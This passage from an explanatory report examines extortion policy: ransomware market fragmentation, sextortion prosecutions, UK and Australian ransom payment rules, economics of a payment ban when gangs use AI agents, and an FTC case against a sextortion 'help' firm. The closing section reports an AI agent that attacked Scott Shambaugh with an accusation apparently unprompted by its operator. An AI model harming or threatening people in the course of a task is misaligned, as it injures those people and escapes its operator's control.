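Even so, the damage to LockBit wasn't permanent. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) lists it among four gangs that together claimed 41% of the quarter's victims. However, Chainalysis first estimated worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million, about 35% below its revised total of $1.25 billion for 2023. Rivals therefore didn't immediately replace all of LockBit's income, although victims' growing reluctance to pay also contributed to the fall.

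The market has also split into more groups. IBM counted 73 extortion groups in 2024 and 109 in 2025, and Black Kite counted 146 active groups in June 2026, more than twice its 2023 figure, according to *Ransom Who?* (2026). If police can carry out three operations a year on the scale of the one against LockBit, a given gang's chance of being targeted has fallen from over 4% to about 2%. Check Point Research points out that breaking up a large gang can also leave victims facing short-lived ones, which have little reason to build decryption tools that work.

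### Sextortion across borders

Sextortionists can go to prison even when they live on another continent. Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two brothers in Nigeria, used hacked Instagram accounts to extort more than 100 people, including a 17-year-old in Michigan who died by suicide in March 2022. Nigeria extradited them in August 2023, and in September 2024 an American court sentenced each to 17 and a half years. An FBI-led operation announced in April 2025 led to 22 more arrests in Nigeria.

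NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, or about 2,300 for each of those 22 arrests. Other forces made arrests too, and one offender can generate many reports, so an offender's chance of arrest is higher than that ratio suggests. But reports rose by 39% in the year after the brothers' sentencing. The prosecutions stopped particular offenders and showed that extradition is possible, but did not visibly reduce the crime.

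The penalty in the Ogoshi case was already severe, so there is more room to raise the chance of arrest than to lengthen sentences. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The case also took two and a half years from the boy's death to the sentence, and an offender with agents could threaten many people in that time.

### Rules on paying and reporting

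Governments can also regulate how victims respond to extortion. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December, sets out a plan to ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The ban is not yet law. The government intends to include it in a National Security Bill, which would also require medium and large organisations to report attacks. They would have to report within 72 hours of discovering an attack and again after 28 days, according to Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026).

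The plan is weaker than the one the Home Office consulted on in January 2025, which would have required victims outside the ban to tell officials before paying. Officials could then have stopped payments that broke sanctions. Under the current plan, the government will learn of a payment only after it is made.

Australia considered banning ransomware payments but decided to require businesses to report them instead, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report any ransom within 72 hours of paying it, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware payment reporting*. Only 6.5% of registered businesses meet that threshold, but they produce about half of the country's output, The Record reports.

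iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026) counted 94 reported payments in the first eight months, 19 of them by operators of critical infrastructure. That is a rate of about 141 a year. Australia produces less than 2% of the world's output, yet 141 is about 6% of the 2,400 payers worldwide in the 2025 scenario. Either gangs hit Australia unusually often, or the scenario has too few payers and too high an average payment.

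The Australian count is probably still too low. Officials found in 2024 that only one victim in five came forward voluntarily, according to TechSpot's *Australia becomes first country to force disclosure of ransomware payments*. The maximum fine for failing to report is A$19,800. If a company thinks it has a one in five chance of being caught, its expected fine for hiding a payment is about A$4,000, which may be less than it expects to lose from publicity.

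The United States has no national ban on paying ransoms, but North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments from paying them. Sanctions also make some payments illegal, and the Treasury can penalise a company for paying a sanctioned criminal even if the company didn't know who was behind the attack. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and in 2026 it opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions, Martin reports. Sanctions are harder to apply as gangs multiply and change their names, because a victim may not know whom it is paying.

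### Would a payment ban work?

The case for banning ransom payments is that criminals will stop attacking organisations that can't pay. A single hospital that refuses gains little, since the gang has already done the damage, but gangs have less reason to attack if they expect every hospital to refuse. A ban gives them a reason to expect refusal before they attack.

With agents, a ban on payments must stop nearly all of them to make extortion unprofitable. If 20 of 100 large organisations would each pay $400,000, a ban might cut that number to two. At the earlier costs of $20,000 for a failed attack by hand and $2,180 for one with agents, a gang working by hand would then lose about $1.2 million attacking all 100, while a gang with agents would still make about $590,000. Attacks with agents would become unprofitable only if fewer than 1 in 184 organisations paid, so even a few secret payments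 would keep them worthwhile. A gang with limited time would still prefer organisations that are free to pay, so the ban would move some attacks to private companies.

Critics also doubt that gangs will notice the ban. Many attack whichever organisation they can get into, and the British government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies the ban covers. A government spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Agents could make a ban more effective, because a gang that can check each victim for a few cents has a reason to skip those that aren't allowed to pay. Hospitals, for example, are easy to recognise by name.

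TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports a warning from negotiators at Sygnia that some gangs might respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats. A ban wouldn't deter attackers who want disruption for political reasons. Victims who pay secretly would risk penalties on top of the ransom, and Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform* records concerns about punishing victims again and about the liability of banks that process illegal payments. The worst case is a hospital with locked systems and no usable backups. Even if the ban eventually drives gangs away, the first hospitals they attack will suffer before the gangs learn that hospitals won't pay.

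The evidence on which side is right is indirect. Cl0p kept launching campaigns after its payment rate had collapsed, so a low rate doesn't quickly end attacks, at least when one break-in reaches hundreds of victims. The Australian figures show that large companies still pay regularly where paying is legal, but not how many would pay in secret under a ban. Britain could give analysts a baseline by starting the reporting duty a year before the ban. The 300 or so businesses that reported voluntarily in the past year are not representative enough to provide one.

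### Paying for help that never comes

Extortion victims can lose money a second time to people who promise to help them. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a case against Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sextortion, and a federal court temporarily halted its business. The FTC alleges that the company took at least $60 million for help that, in many cases, it never provided. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

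*Sextortion "help" firm took $60 million from victims, FTC alleges* (Arntz, 2026) describes a company that allegedly charged between $1,499 and $20,000 for a first package, which was supposed to include locating the offender and reporting the crime to the police. The FTC accuses the company of inventing chat transcripts and presenting coordinates saved in advance as the offender's location. The company also allegedly discouraged customers from blocking their blackmailers, then pressed them to buy a second package.

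According to Smalley (2026), the alleged scheme ran from February 2023 to July 2026. It would therefore have brought in about $17 million a year, almost 40% of the $44 million in losses that sextortion victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Even the cheapest package cost more than the $1,374 average loss in an extortion complaint.

Anyone who receives a frightening threat is a possible customer for such a firm, including people who would never pay the extortionist. If agents double the number of threats and the payment rate halves, extortionists earn the same as before, but a dishonest rescuer has twice as many people to sell to. Estimates of what extortion costs victims should therefore count rescuers' fees separately. Police and platforms can reduce these fees by making free help easy to find, because a panicking victim who searches online may see a rescuer's advert first.

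### When an agent threatens someone unprompted

Criminal law is hard to apply when no person intended the threat. US federal laws on extortion and stalking require intent, and in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors of threats must show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether the words would be taken as threatening. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh posted an accusation, not a threat, and prosecution would also be difficult if its operator really didn't order or read the post. An operator who learns that an agent is threatening people and leaves it running has a much weaker defense.

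Civil claims are more promising, because a victim can often win by showing that the defendant was careless. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to someone who lets an agent send messages on their behalf.

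Since January 2026, a California law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. They allow compensation for medically recognised psychological harm, so a developer might have to pay if a defective agent terrorised someone.

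All of these routes require a defendant whom the victim can name. The operator of the agent in Shambaugh's case came forward only anonymously, and a victim can't collect damages from someone who hasn't been identified. Only the companies that host agents or supply their models may have records that identify the person responsible.
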